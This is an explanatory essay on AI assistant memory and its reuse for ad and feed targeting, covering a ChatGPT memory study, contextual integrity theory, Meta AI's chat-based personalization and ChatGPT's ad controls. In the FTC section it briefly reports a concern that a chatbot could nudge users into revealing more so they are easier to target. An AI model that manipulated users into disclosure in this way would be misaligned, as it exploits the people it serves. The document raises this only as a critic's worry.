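# Should an AI assistant's memory of a user ever inform the targeting of other products?

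## How assistant memory works, how targeting works, and what contextual integrity asks

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. The large ones now have a memory, meaning they keep information about a user and use it beyond the conversation in which the user gave it. Assistant memory covers saved facts, past chats and inferences (conclusions the system draws about the user that the user never stated).

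An assistant's memory saves users from repeating details such as their job, allergies or unfinished projects. It is also worth money to sellers because it can inform targeting, which means choosing which ad, feed item or message a person sees based on information about them. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. If a user has ad personalization switched on, OpenAI can use past chats and memory to help choose the ads, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*. This is an example of reuse, which means using assistant memory for a purpose other than helping the user with what they asked. Critics of reuse consider it a breach of confidence. Defenders say that ads help pay for free access and that people might want some of them.

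Suppose a user who has lost their job and is behind on rent asks an assistant for help with a budget. To get useful help, they have to say how much rent they owe, how much they have left in savings and when they next expect money. A week later, they ask for cheap dinner ideas. It would be odd if the assistant had forgotten the budget, but it is much less obvious whether the unpaid rent should also affect which ads appear under the dinner ideas.

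### From a conversation to a stored memory

The word "memory" is slightly misleading, because telling an assistant something almost never changes the underlying language model. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026), by Setu Loomba and Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen, distinguishes what a model learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, from its context, which is the text it can use while answering, and from what the application saves for later. A memory feature saves text and later puts some of it back into the context.

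For the user with the budget, it goes roughly like this:

1. The user types that they lost their job and owe two months' rent.
2. The system extracts something worth keeping, perhaps a one-line entry ("User is behind on rent"), or works the news into a running summary of the user.
3. It stores the result. The store may be a structured profile, a list of entries, a set of conversation summaries, or an archive of old chats that the system can search with embeddings (lists of numbers that put texts of similar meaning close together).
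4. When the user asks about dinner, the system looks for stored material that seems relevant and hands it to the model along with the new message. The model suggests lentils.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes an older list of separate saved memories and a newer "improved memory" that continually updates a broader summary. The system searches the user's history only when it predicts that the search will help. Depending on the user's plan and region, it can also draw on files and connected apps, which are other services, such as Gmail, that the user lets the assistant read. Connected apps make a big difference, because the assistant can learn about a user's rent from a landlord's email even if the user never mentions it.

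A company can find and delete this information because it is in ordinary storage. This is much harder with facts that a model has absorbed into its parameters, which engineers call memorisation. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) stress this difference between a memory feature and memorisation in *Beyond Disclosure*. But OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and that the option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place.

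An assistant's memory can also store mistakes. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. A system that infers too much concludes that the user can eat gluten, and the error shapes later recommendations until somebody notices.

### What 2,050 memory entries contained

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the best study so far of what such a store holds. Its participants were 80 regular ChatGPT users from the crowdsourcing site Prolific, mostly in the United States and western Europe, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. They obtained their ChatGPT records through their right of access under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them to the researchers. The researchers searched the records for the traces that ChatGPT's memory tool leaves when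 it saves something, and found 2,050 entries from 1,058 conversations by 65 of the 80 people.

Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT started the other 96% itself. The researchers sorted the messages by searching for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". The phrases they list are English, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the true share of requested entries may be higher, but it would have to be far higher to change the finding that ChatGPT started most entries itself.

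The researchers found personal data in 28% of entries and data in the GDPR's special categories, such as health or religion, in 7%. Among participants, 62% had economic information stored, 54% had at least one special-category entry, and 35% had health information stored, although OpenAI says in its documentation that ChatGPT is trained not to save sensitive details unprompted. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the entries, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on average, so the legal categories are approximate. The 28% is probably low in a strict legal sense, since the GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, and every entry belongs to somebody's account.

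Psychological information, meaning what the person wanted, intended, felt or believed, appeared in 52% of the entries. GPT-4o and the human annotators agreed on this 93% of the time. Desires were the most common type, appearing in 73% of the psychological entries, compared with 14% for emotions. One entry recorded that the user relied on ChatGPT for advice because they had little money and limited access to doctors. Dash and colleagues contrast this with older ad platforms, which sort people into broad interest groups from their clicks and likes. An assistant has to remember a person's goals to help with them, but those goals are also close to what an advertiser would pay to know.

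The paper reports that 84% of memory entries are grounded in the user's own words. That figure measures roughly how much of an entry's wording also appears in the user's history, which here includes earlier memory entries written by ChatGPT. When entries are compared only with the message that triggered them, the overlap falls to 47%. In a more informative check of whether each entry followed from the conversation, GPT-4o rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In a typical weakly supported entry, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana" after a participant asked for bands like Nirvana. That mistake is harmless, but a similar leap from a question about payday loans to "User needs a loan" would matter more if it were used to choose ads.

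### How a system chooses an ad or a feed item

*Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, 2025) describes how online advertising works. An advertiser registers a campaign with an ad network and describes the audience it wants, such as busy people looking for a convenient meal. When someone opens a web page, the page sends the network a request with information about the page and an identifier for the visitor. The network runs a targeting model and an auction, and the winning ad appears. If the visitor later buys the product, the network credits the sale to an ad and reports the totals to the advertiser, who adjusts the next campaign.

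A raw signal, such as a click, a search or a typed sentence, usually becomes a label. Google's *Restricted targeting in Personalized advertising* lists ready-made audiences that advertisers can pick, including "in-market" segments (people who seem about to buy something), "affinity" segments (people with a lasting interest) and life events. On a smaller scale, ChatGPT's ad settings include a tab of interests inferred from how the user reacts to ads, according to the trade publication Search Engine Land. Labels can be blunt. One commercial audience that Hogan and colleagues cite is called "strugglers and strivers – credit reliant", which would fit the user with the rent arrears.

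A contextual ad depends only on what is on the screen or in the current conversation, like an ad for saucepans beside a recipe. A personalized ad depends partly on stored information about the person, so the same ad can appear a week later beside something unrelated.

Stored information influences targeting through the ad auction. In ChatGPT, advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations where their product might be relevant, and set a maximum bid. A "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" then picks among the eligible ads, according to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. In the textbook form of such an auction, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its estimated relevance. The ad with the highest score wins, and its advertiser pays the runner-up's score divided by the winning ad's relevance, which is just enough to beat the runner-up.

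An example with invented numbers shows how memory can change which ad wins. Our user asks for cheap dinners. A grocery chain bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.4, for a score of 1.2. A lender bids $5, but loans have little to do with dinner, so its relevance is 0.2 and its score is 1.0. The grocer wins and pays 1.0 / 0.4 = $2.50. If the system also consults memory and finds the rent arrears, it might raise the lender's relevance to 0.5, which brings its score to 2.5. The lender then wins and pays 1.2 / 0.5 = $2.40, less than the grocer would have paid. The stored information determined which ad the user saw, even though it stayed inside the company and the lender learned nothing about this user before the ad appeared.

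Feeds work in much the same way, usually without the bids. The system predicts how likely a person is to watch, click on or reply to each candidate item, then ranks the items by those predictions. Memory can shift the predictions just as it shifted the lender's relevance.

### Four degrees of reuse

How far the information travels makes a large difference, and arguments about "using AI chats for ads" often mix up quite different distances.

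1. **The current conversation only.** The user asks for a budget and sees an ad for a budgeting app under the answer. This is a contextual ad. Nothing comes out of storage.
2. **Stored memory within the same product.** The user asks about dinner and sees a loan ad, because last week's conversation about rent is in memory. ChatGPT's personalized ads draw on memory at this distance.
3. **Transfer to another product of the same company.** The user tells the assistant about the rent and later sees the loan ad in a social feed or a video app that the same company runs.
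4. **Transfer to outsiders.** The company gives the lender, or a data broker, the user's details or a list with the user on it.

Companies tend to set their strictest limits on what outsiders can see. OpenAI promises that advertisers never receive chats, memories or names, only totals such as views and clicks. This promise is useful, but it covers less than it seems to. Hogan and colleagues prove that an ad system useful enough for market research must leak something about the groups it reaches, even if it protects each individual. For example, an advertiser can run an ad with and without a toddler in it to learn whether its audience includes many parents. Clicks can also reveal information about the person clicking. OpenAI notes that advertisers in ChatGPT can add tracking tags to the links in their ads, so a lender could tag a campaign whose hints describe people in arrears. Arriving through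 that link suggests to the lender that someone may be in arrears, but doesn't prove it, because the hints do not guarantee where an ad appears.

### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and restated in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019). It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, and a flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Patients lose no privacy by telling doctors about their symptoms, nor do tenants by telling landlords about their income, but a priest who repeats a confession violates privacy because he breaks the norms of confession. Since the theory equates privacy with neither secrecy nor consent, the user in the example did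 not give up privacy by typing, and a switch in the settings would not be enough to protect it.

A full description of an information flow has five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The sender and recipient each act in some role, such as doctor, friend or employer. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may pass, such as in confidence, with consent, because the law requires it, or in exchange for money. Consent is therefore one possible condition among many. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, cautions against relying on it too heavily because nobody can grasp all the relevant facts when clicking "agree".

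Here are the parameters for the job-loss example, both when the information goes to the assistant and when it is then used to help choose a lender's ad.

| | User to assistant | Memory to a lender's ad |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The user |
| Sender | The user | The company, from stored memory |
| Recipient | The assistant, as a helper with budgets | The company's ad system, as a seller of ad space |
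| Information type | Lost job, rent owed, savings | An inference, such as "likely to want a loan" |
| Transmission principle | Given in order to get help, and in confidence | Used under an ad setting, for an advertiser's money |

Only the subject stays the same. One could quarrel with the recipient row, since the same company stands behind both the assistant and the ad system, and someone might say that nothing has flowed anywhere. The theory has an answer in its idea of roles: a firm acting as a budgeting helper and the same firm selling ad space are different recipients, much as a doctor who also sells insurance would be. Nissenbaum has also come close to accepting a sixth parameter, use, which the computer scientist Anupam Datta urged on her. What moved her was company takeovers, where one firm buys another and gets its data without any of the restrictions that would have applied had the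 data moved between them. Reuse inside a single product raises the same difficulty. (European law has a related rule, purpose limitation, against using data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which it was collected.)

Companies and laws often single out certain types of information for protection, but financial distress is frequently not among them. The GDPR's special categories cover health, religion, political opinions and several others, but not debt. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics "including personal health, mental health, or politics". Money trouble is not on that list, although "including" suggests the list may not be complete, and financial-services companies may advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria. Google's *Personalized advertising* policy, by contrast, forbids advertisers to target people by "negative financial status", one of 21 sensitive interest categories,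 as PPC Land's *Google tightens Demand Gen and Discovery ad serving for sensitive categories* reported.

Even when a category is on the list, someone has to decide what belongs in it. *How to correctly tag negative financial status-related content*, a guide from Raptive, which manages ads for websites, classifies a page on how to file for unemployment as negative financial status, but treats job sites and budget-friendly meals as general interest. The user in the example could switch between these two kinds of topics several times in one conversation.

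Nissenbaum presumes that an information flow violates contextual integrity if it departs from established norms, but this presumption can be rebutted. She weighs the new flow against the old norm by considering the interests of everyone affected, general ethical and political values, and the purposes of the particular setting. In medicine, for example, patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away. Medicine then fails to serve its purpose, even if advertisers benefit.

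Under this test, the lender's ad has some benefits. The lender gains a customer, the company gains a few dollars, and the revenue helps fund the service for free users. This matters because some of them have just lost their jobs and cannot afford an ad-free plan. But the ad also reaches a person when a bad loan is easiest to sell. And budgeting help works only if people are frank about what they owe. If they expect frankness to bring loan offers, some will understate their debts or not ask for help, though how many is an empirical question. An ad for a rent-relief scheme that the user qualifies for would involve nearly the same flow of information, but it may well help with what the user came for. So contextual integrity allows some reuse, but whoever wants the new flow has to justify it, and whether they succeed can depend on what the ad offers and to whom.

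Contextual integrity also counts against some uses that involve no advertising. KC and colleagues describe an assistant that draws on what a user said while seeking health advice when it later drafts an email to a colleague. The information has crossed from one setting into another, even though there is no ad, no outsider has access to the memory, and the user may have chosen to switch the memory feature on. They conclude that a system should track the setting in which it got each piece of information, and not retrieve by similarity of meaning alone. Ad auctions have the same weakness because they reward relevance, and the rent arrears were highly relevant to the lender's ad.

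### Does the theory just defend existing customs?

Contextual integrity starts from established norms, so it looks biased toward whatever people are used to. *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (van de Poel, 2022) applies this objection to the philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill's proposal to extend contextual integrity from privacy to technological change in general. Van de Poel argues that the approach can miss morally important effects of a technology, and that its conservatism is a problem when the situation is really new. O'Neill replied that the approach has ways of balancing caution against the need for change.

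Nissenbaum partly accepts this criticism. She writes that always siding with established norms would make the theory "exceedingly conservative" and leave it no basis for criticising either the old norm or the new practice. Her second step therefore allows a new flow to be judged better than the old norm. She starts with a presumption in favour of the old norm because she presumes it reflects a settled compromise among many interests. She concedes that critics may call this naive and suspect that customs mostly suit the powerful. If so, she hopes the same evaluation will expose those customs. She has also dropped the requirement to find an older practice for comparison, so one can map a new flow and judge it directly by interests, values and purposes. This change matters most for assistants, because there is no long-standing custom about what they may do with what users confide in them.

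In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues nearly the opposite, that norms are too easy to move. A company that changes its practices in small steps never departs far enough from expectations to provoke a complaint, and once people are used to the result, it becomes the norm that the theory protects. He adds that the parties will disagree about what the setting is. Nissenbaum has compared web search to a visit to the library, where reading habits are confidential, but Google could answer that its users are customers of an ad-funded business. Diamantis also points out that libraries ask for identification before they lend anything.

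Both complaints apply well to assistants. Abhisek Dash, the memory study's lead author, said of ChatGPT that "the system is acting as your advisor, your friend, your doctor, your lawyer", as Tech Times UK reported in October 2026. Users expect strict confidentiality from people in those roles but not from an ad-supported website, and the longer ads run beneath an assistant's answers, the easier it becomes to defend comparing it to such a website. Companies can shift what users expect, which is a good reason to rely less on current expectations and more on the purposes of the help users ask for. Someone who is behind on rent needs an honest budget whether or not they are used to the ads. Diamantis would answer that purposes and values are also open to dispute, and that the side with more lawyers tends to win. He is probably right about courtrooms, but he also says that he has no better theory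 and that the alternatives may be worse.

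## Meta AI: conversations that shape feeds and ads

Meta has built an assistant, Meta AI, into its apps Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On October 1, 2025, Meta (2025) announced in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* that it would start using people's conversations with the assistant to choose the posts, short videos ("reels") and ads they see elsewhere in its apps. More than a billion people a month were using Meta AI at the time.

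Meta began notifying users by in-app notification and email on October 7, and the change took effect on December 16. Conversations from before then are not used, according to Fortune (2025). Wang (2025) reported in *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* that the launch excluded the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea. In its announcement, Meta gave no reason for excluding any region and said it hoped to extend the change "everywhere soon", though European courts had already ruled against the company over how it combines data for ads.

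The policy covers typed and spoken conversations with everything Meta calls "AI at Meta", which, according to Gizmodo, includes the chatbot and the AI features on Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. Meta promises to use the microphone only with permission and while the person is actively using a feature that needs it, so the policy doesn't mean that a phone listens to its owner's private conversations.

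Meta uses AI conversations across the accounts a user has linked in its Accounts Center. If a user has not added WhatsApp there, what they tell Meta AI in WhatsApp will not affect what they see on Facebook or Instagram. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that the new privacy policy also allows Meta to use AI conversations for ads on Meta Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' apps.

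### From a chat about hiking to an ad for boots

Meta gives the example of a user who chats with Meta AI about hiking. Meta may infer that the user is interested in hiking, just as it would if they had liked a hiking page. The user might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for hiking boots.

The same inference can move a post about trails up the feed and help an ad for boots win its auction.

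Meta's comparison of a conversation to a like is reasonable when the subject is hiking. But people like pages publicly, on a site they know tracks their clicks, whereas they talk to an assistant to get something done and explain themselves as they go. Someone who wants an easy trail may mention a bad knee, a recent divorce and how little they can spend on boots, none of which a like would reveal.

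### The job-loss example and the excluded topics

Meta promises not to show people ads based on conversations about their health, religion, politics, philosophical beliefs, race or ethnicity, sexual orientation or trade union membership. The list is close to the GDPR's special categories and, like them, leaves out money and employment.

The promise also covers only ads. Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to use specially protected information that people "choose to provide" for personalizing features and content, including the Facebook and Instagram feeds, "but not to show you ads". On a plain reading, someone who tells Meta AI about an illness has chosen to provide that information, though Meta may have meant something narrower, such as filling in the religion field on a profile.

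The table runs three versions of the job-loss example through these rules.

| What the user tells Meta AI | Ads | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| They lost their job and owe two months' rent | No excluded topic applies | No excluded topic applies |
| They lost their job because of a back injury, and owe rent | Meta excludes the injury, but not the rent | The policy appears to allow both |
| Their employer fired them after they joined a union, and they owe rent | Meta excludes the union membership, but not the rent | The policy appears to allow both |

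Meta can still use the rent arrears for ads in every version. Its separate rules for advertisers may limit how a lender can pick its audience, but the list of excluded topics does not protect this user. Even when a topic is on the list, a system has to separate it from the rest of what the person said. If a user owes rent because of hospital bills, their explanation involves both debt and health, and either would lead to an ad for a medical loan.

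### Feeds have no advertiser, but they do have an aim

Meta has a financial interest in personalizing feeds as well as ads, even though no advertiser pays for a hiking group to appear in someone's feed. Feed ranking usually aims to get people to watch, click and reply, and Meta earns money from the ads they see while they stay. Advertising made up 98% of Meta's projected annual revenue of $196 billion, according to Fortune.

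In an engineering post, Meta (2025) describes the goal of GEM, a large model behind its ad recommendations, as "joint optimization of both user and advertiser objectives". Even in a feed, where there is no advertiser's objective to satisfy, Meta has its own interest in how long the user stays, which can differ from what the user would want on reflection.

Suppose a feed ranks videos by the chance that the user will watch to the end, and it gives a cousin's holiday video a 20% chance and a reel called "How I cleared my debts in 30 days" a 10% chance. After the budgeting conversation, the system raises its estimate for the reel to 35% and ranks it above the cousin's video. Nobody paid Meta for the higher ranking, but the man in the reel may be selling a $400 course. A food bank's post could rise in the same way and help the user, but only if the system also predicts that the user will watch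 it.

The user is also less likely to notice a conversation's influence on their feed. Ads are labeled, and most people understand that somebody wants to sell them something, but a reel about debt looks like any other reel. The user would have to remember the previous order of their feed to see that it had changed. Naidu found that Facebook's revised policy no longer lists the factors that influence the feed or links to the tools for managing it, although the tools still exist.

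The feed could matter more than the ads for some users. A person who tells Meta AI about an eating disorder should see no ads chosen on that basis, but the policy seems to allow a feed full of dieting videos. A well-designed system might show them videos about recovery instead, but the published rules don't determine which they will see.

### Why critics say there is no opt-out

Meta's announcement tells users "You're in Control" and points them to Ads Preferences and feed controls, where they can adjust what they see. Yet Wang reported that users cannot opt out, and Roytburg (2025) wrote in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* that their only option is not to use Meta AI. Both accounts are accurate. Someone who keeps seeing loan ads can ask for fewer of them, but cannot stop Meta from using their AI conversations to choose what they see. The closest users can get to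 opting out is to keep WhatsApp unlinked, which only helps those who talk to Meta AI there.

Meta has shown that it can let people control the use of their data according to where it came from. In June 2026 it announced that information from other businesses, such as what people buy on their websites, which it had long used for ads, would also be used for feeds and Meta AI's answers, according to Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026). A setting called "Activity from other businesses" lets people refuse the use of this information for personalizing either ads or other content. eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026) reported at the end of July that the change had begun.

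Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* that Meta dropped an older setting that let people disconnect this outside activity from their accounts, and that the remaining setting does not stop Meta from collecting the data. Still, the remaining setting gives users more say over their shopping history than they have over their conversations with the assistant.

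Since the June change, information also moves in both directions. What a user tells Meta AI can change their feed, and what they do on a lender's website can change what Meta AI tells them, if the lender shares that activity with Meta. A budgeting assistant could use this, for example, to warn the user about an expensive loan, but it could also start treating the loan as something the user likes.

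Meta revised its privacy policy again on July 23, 2026, adding details about how it personalizes AI features and about agentic AI, which carries out actions for the user. ConductAtlas compared the two versions and found that Meta still uses AI conversations for ads. The exclusion for specially protected information still applies only to ads.

### Which of the five parameters changed

The information is usually about the user who shared it, but not always. Naidu noted that Meta also records what other people tell its AI about a user. If a woman asks Meta AI how to help her brother with his rent, the information is about her brother, who didn't share it with Meta AI himself.

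The sender changes from the user to Meta, which passes on an inference from what it has stored. The recipient changes from an assistant to the systems that fill a feed and sell ads, often in a different app. The type of information also changes, more for some topics than others. "Interested in hiking" is close to what the hiker said. But the person behind on rent gave a figure for a budget, and Meta may turn it into a prediction about which videos or loans will tempt them.

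The transmission principle changes most. The user gave the information to get help, and Meta uses it under a general policy that it announced but does not let users refuse. Meta could reply that everything stays within one company and that its users have long known their activity shapes what they see. That fairly describes likes and follows, and it may be enough to justify ads for hiking boots, since the stakes are low and many hikers would welcome them. It is a much weaker justification for using a conversation about unpaid rent. Meta tends to defend the policy with pleasant examples, such as hiking or a family vacation, but the policy applies equally to conversations about unpaid rent.

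### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

On October 30, 2025, 36 organizations, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to investigate and to make Meta suspend the plan. EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025) starts from an order the FTC secured against Facebook in 2020, after an earlier privacy case. The order requires the company to assess the privacy risks of each new or modified practice, document its safeguards and keep records for the FTC. The groups argue that using chats for ads is plainly a new or modified practice. This is their strongest argument because it requires no proof of harm. They ask the FTC to confirm publicly whether it has reviewed an assessment, but they do not allege that Meta skipped it.

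The groups also complain about notice. The 2020 order forbids Meta to misrepresent how far it keeps information private. Meta launched its AI assistants in September 2023, and the groups found that its disclosures mentioned training AI on the conversations but not using them for ads until Meta announced the change two years later. They quote the email to users: "We'll start using your interactions with AIs to personalize your experiences and ads." The email is brief but mentions both the AI and the ads. The in-app notice was vaguer. According to Ars Technica's *Meta won’t allow users to opt out of targeted ads*, the notice initially invited people only to learn how Meta would use their "info in new ways".

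Meta gave more than two months' warning and excluded earlier conversations, so it is hard to argue that it tricked people about the chats it later used. A better complaint is that people got used to confiding in the assistant before their chats affected ads, and a notice that many will dismiss is unlikely to change that habit.

In their letter, the groups also invoke Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The groups name loss of privacy, discrimination and a chilling of free expression as injuries. Meta could reply that these are avoidable because nobody has to use Meta AI, but the strength of that reply depends on whether people understand what they would be avoiding. The groups want Meta to get opt-in consent from adults before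 any such use, and they want a ban on it for minors. They also urge the FTC to finalize its 2023 proposal to change the 2020 order so that Meta could not make money from minors' data.

Meta calls the policy a "natural progression". According to Roytburg, Christy Harris, Meta's privacy policy manager, told reporters that people already assumed their chats influenced the ads they saw, and that Meta wanted to be "super transparent" before the practice began. If Harris is right, the policy surprised fewer people than the groups suppose. But people can expect a practice without accepting it, and Harris's argument is close to what Diamantis warned about, where people come to expect what they once suspected and that expectation is then used to justify the practice.

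Meta also stressed that it would not put ads inside the conversations. This keeps advertisers away while a user is asking for advice. It also makes the link between conversations and ads harder to see, because someone who sees a loan ad on Instagram has little reason to connect it to a conversation on Messenger. For teenagers, Meta pointed to its existing limits on sensitive content, which those under 16 cannot loosen without a parent's permission.

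The linguist Emily Bender told Roytburg that the next worry is whether the chatbot will start nudging people to reveal things that make them easier to target. She offered no evidence that Meta AI does this, but the policy gives Meta a reason to prefer a revealing conversation to a short one, even when the short one would have helped the user just as much.

The FTC did not stop the launch, and The Record's *Privacy advocates see risk in new Meta policy that uses AI chats* confirmed that Meta went ahead in December as planned. In November 2026, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* that a working group of Japan's communications ministry had asked four large companies how they handle user data. Meta said it uses the Meta AI conversations of users aged 18 and over for ads, an age limit that its original announcement did not mention. Google and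 TikTok said they do not use chatbot conversations to target ads. LY Corporation, which runs the messaging app Line, shows ads that match the current question and was still considering whether to use past conversations.

The working group also found that none of the four companies automatically deletes a user's data when the user refuses its use for ads, and that Meta can take up to 90 days to complete a deletion request. It urged the ministry to establish soon how companies use what people tell their chatbots for ads and for training AI.

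## ChatGPT: memory used to choose ads beside the answer

Meta shows no ads in conversations with its assistant, but users can't stop it from using those conversations to target ads. OpenAI puts ads directly below ChatGPT's answers, but gives users a switch that stops past chats and memory from influencing those ads.

OpenAI's test of ads in the United States at first covered logged-in adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. Subscribers to Plus, Pro and the business and education plans see no ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August the ad system was earning at an annual rate of $1 billion. By October 21 it covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

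### How an ad gets below an answer

OpenAI's system judges an ad's relevance by comparing the subject of the current conversation and what the user seems to want with the ad's title, text and landing page, and with the advertiser's context hints and targeting choices. If the user has personalization on, the system also uses what OpenAI calls "select signals" from the rest of their ChatGPT activity. OpenAI does not list which memories qualify. The ad that wins the auction appears below the answer, but often there is no ad. A spokesperson said that OpenAI has no target for how often people see ads, according to AdExchanger's *I asked ChatGPT where my ads were but it was wrong*.

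Search Engine Roundtable's *First ChatGPT Ads Share Little Data To Advertisers* (2026) summarizes a report in The Information that in March, advertisers using the first version had to buy space through phone calls and emailed spreadsheets and got almost no data back. By the end of August, most campaigns used bids for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. This change makes memory more valuable to OpenAI. When advertisers pay for each showing, OpenAI earns the same amount whether or not anyone clicks, but when they pay per click, it earns nothing from an ad that people ignore, so better predictions of what people will click bring in money directly.

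Here is an auction with invented numbers. The user who is behind on rent asks for ideas for a cheap day out. A theme park bids $4 a click and a cash-advance app bids $2. From this conversation alone, the system estimates that each ad has a 1% chance of a click. Memory of the lost job and overdue rent raises the estimate for the app to 3%.

| | Bid per click | Value of one showing without memory | Value of one showing with memory |
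|---|---|---|---|
| Theme park | $4 | 1% × $4 = 4 cents | 1% × $4 = 4 cents |
| Cash-advance app | $2 | 1% × $2 = 2 cents | 3% × $2 = 6 cents |

Memory lets the app win the ad space from the theme park, although the app bid half as much. If the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up, the theme park would pay $2 a click without memory, and OpenAI could expect to earn 2 cents each time it showed the ad. With memory, the app would pay about $1.33 a click but get three times as many clicks, so OpenAI could expect to earn 4 cents a showing, twice as much.

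OpenAI's ranking includes other factors, and it has not published the formula. But this calculation does not include whether the ad is good for the user. A debt-advice charity would also win if it bid $2 and got the same boost from memory.

### The two switches and the ad-free option

OpenAI offers one switch for personalized ads and another for past chats and memory. They have different effects, and neither removes ads.

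| Choice | Does the user see ads? | What can influence them |
|---|---|---|
| Both switches on | Yes | Current conversation, past chats, memory, history with ads |
| Past chats and memory off | Yes | Current conversation, history with ads |
| Personalized ads off | Yes | Current conversation, plus basics such as general location and language |
| Ads-Free | No | |

A user can therefore let ChatGPT remember their budget but keep that information from affecting the ads, without losing messages or features. This fits contextual integrity better than Meta's policy because it separates using memory to help the user from using it to choose ads. However, it works only for users who find and understand the setting.

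ChatGPT's answers can bring information from memory into the current conversation. Suppose a user asks for dinner ideas and ChatGPT, drawing on memory, begins its answer with "Since you're behind on rent, here are some meals under $2." OpenAI includes "personalized model responses" among the signals it uses when personalized ads are on. This implies that it doesn't use them when personalized ads are off, but OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly. If it still uses them then, memory could influence an ad that OpenAI describes as based only on the current chat.

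People on the Free plan can also switch to Ads-Free at no charge, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation and deep research. When they reach a limit, they may see a banner with options to upgrade or turn ads back on. Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, have to see ads unless they pay more or return to the Free plan and switch to Ads-Free.

The user with the budget could easily hit the lower message limit in a long planning session, and they can't afford Plus. But they don't need Ads-Free to keep their memory out of the ad auction, because the memory switch does that at no cost.

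### Temporary chats, sensitive topics and minors

Temporary Chats show no ads, and ChatGPT neither uses nor updates memory in them. The user could work out the budget in one, but ChatGPT would not remember it the following week.

OpenAI's ban on ads near sensitive topics restricts where ads appear but doesn't restrict what information the system uses to choose them. Someone might discuss their depression on Monday, see no ads, and ask about bedding on Thursday. The ban doesn't determine whether Monday's conversation can affect Thursday's ad. Meta's promise not to show ads based on conversations about health would cover this case, at least on paper. OpenAI states in its *US privacy policy* (2026) that it doesn't process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people. That may rule out using Monday's conversation to choose the bedding ad, depending on how broadly OpenAI reads "sensitive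 data".

The placement rule has also become looser. In January and February, OpenAI promised to keep ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics". By late October, it had dropped the word "regulated" from its help page. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that the rules had changed four times since March. Because finance is a regulated industry, the user in the job-loss example now has less reason to expect no ads beside a conversation about debt.

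OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it knows or predicts belong to someone under 18. The prediction draws on the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI is using inferences from behavior to withhold ads. Few people would object to this kind of reuse. However, the prediction can be wrong, and it depends on the user having an account. OpenAI now also shows ads to logged-out users, and says those ads are suitable for all ages.

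### What advertisers get and what they send

Besides the totals that OpenAI reports to them, advertisers see any messages that a user chooses to send them through an ad.

Under its US privacy policy, OpenAI may also receive information from advertisers about what people buy from them. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media test of the ad system, found that advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the test, *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), OpenAI said that an advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users before it can target the people on a list or adjust its bids for them. OpenAI also said that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours and that advertisers cannot see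 who matched.

The minimum prevents an advertiser from singling out one person, but a large lender that meets OpenAI's criteria could still upload a list of everyone who has asked it for a loan and bid more to reach them. If someone on that list has told ChatGPT about unpaid rent, the lender would bid more because they are on the list, and ChatGPT's memory of the rent could raise the predicted chance that they click.

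### Different defaults in different regions

| Where | Ads began | Can memory influence them? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | February 9, 2026 | Yes, unless the user turns this off |
| United Kingdom | June 6, 2026 | Only if the user consents |
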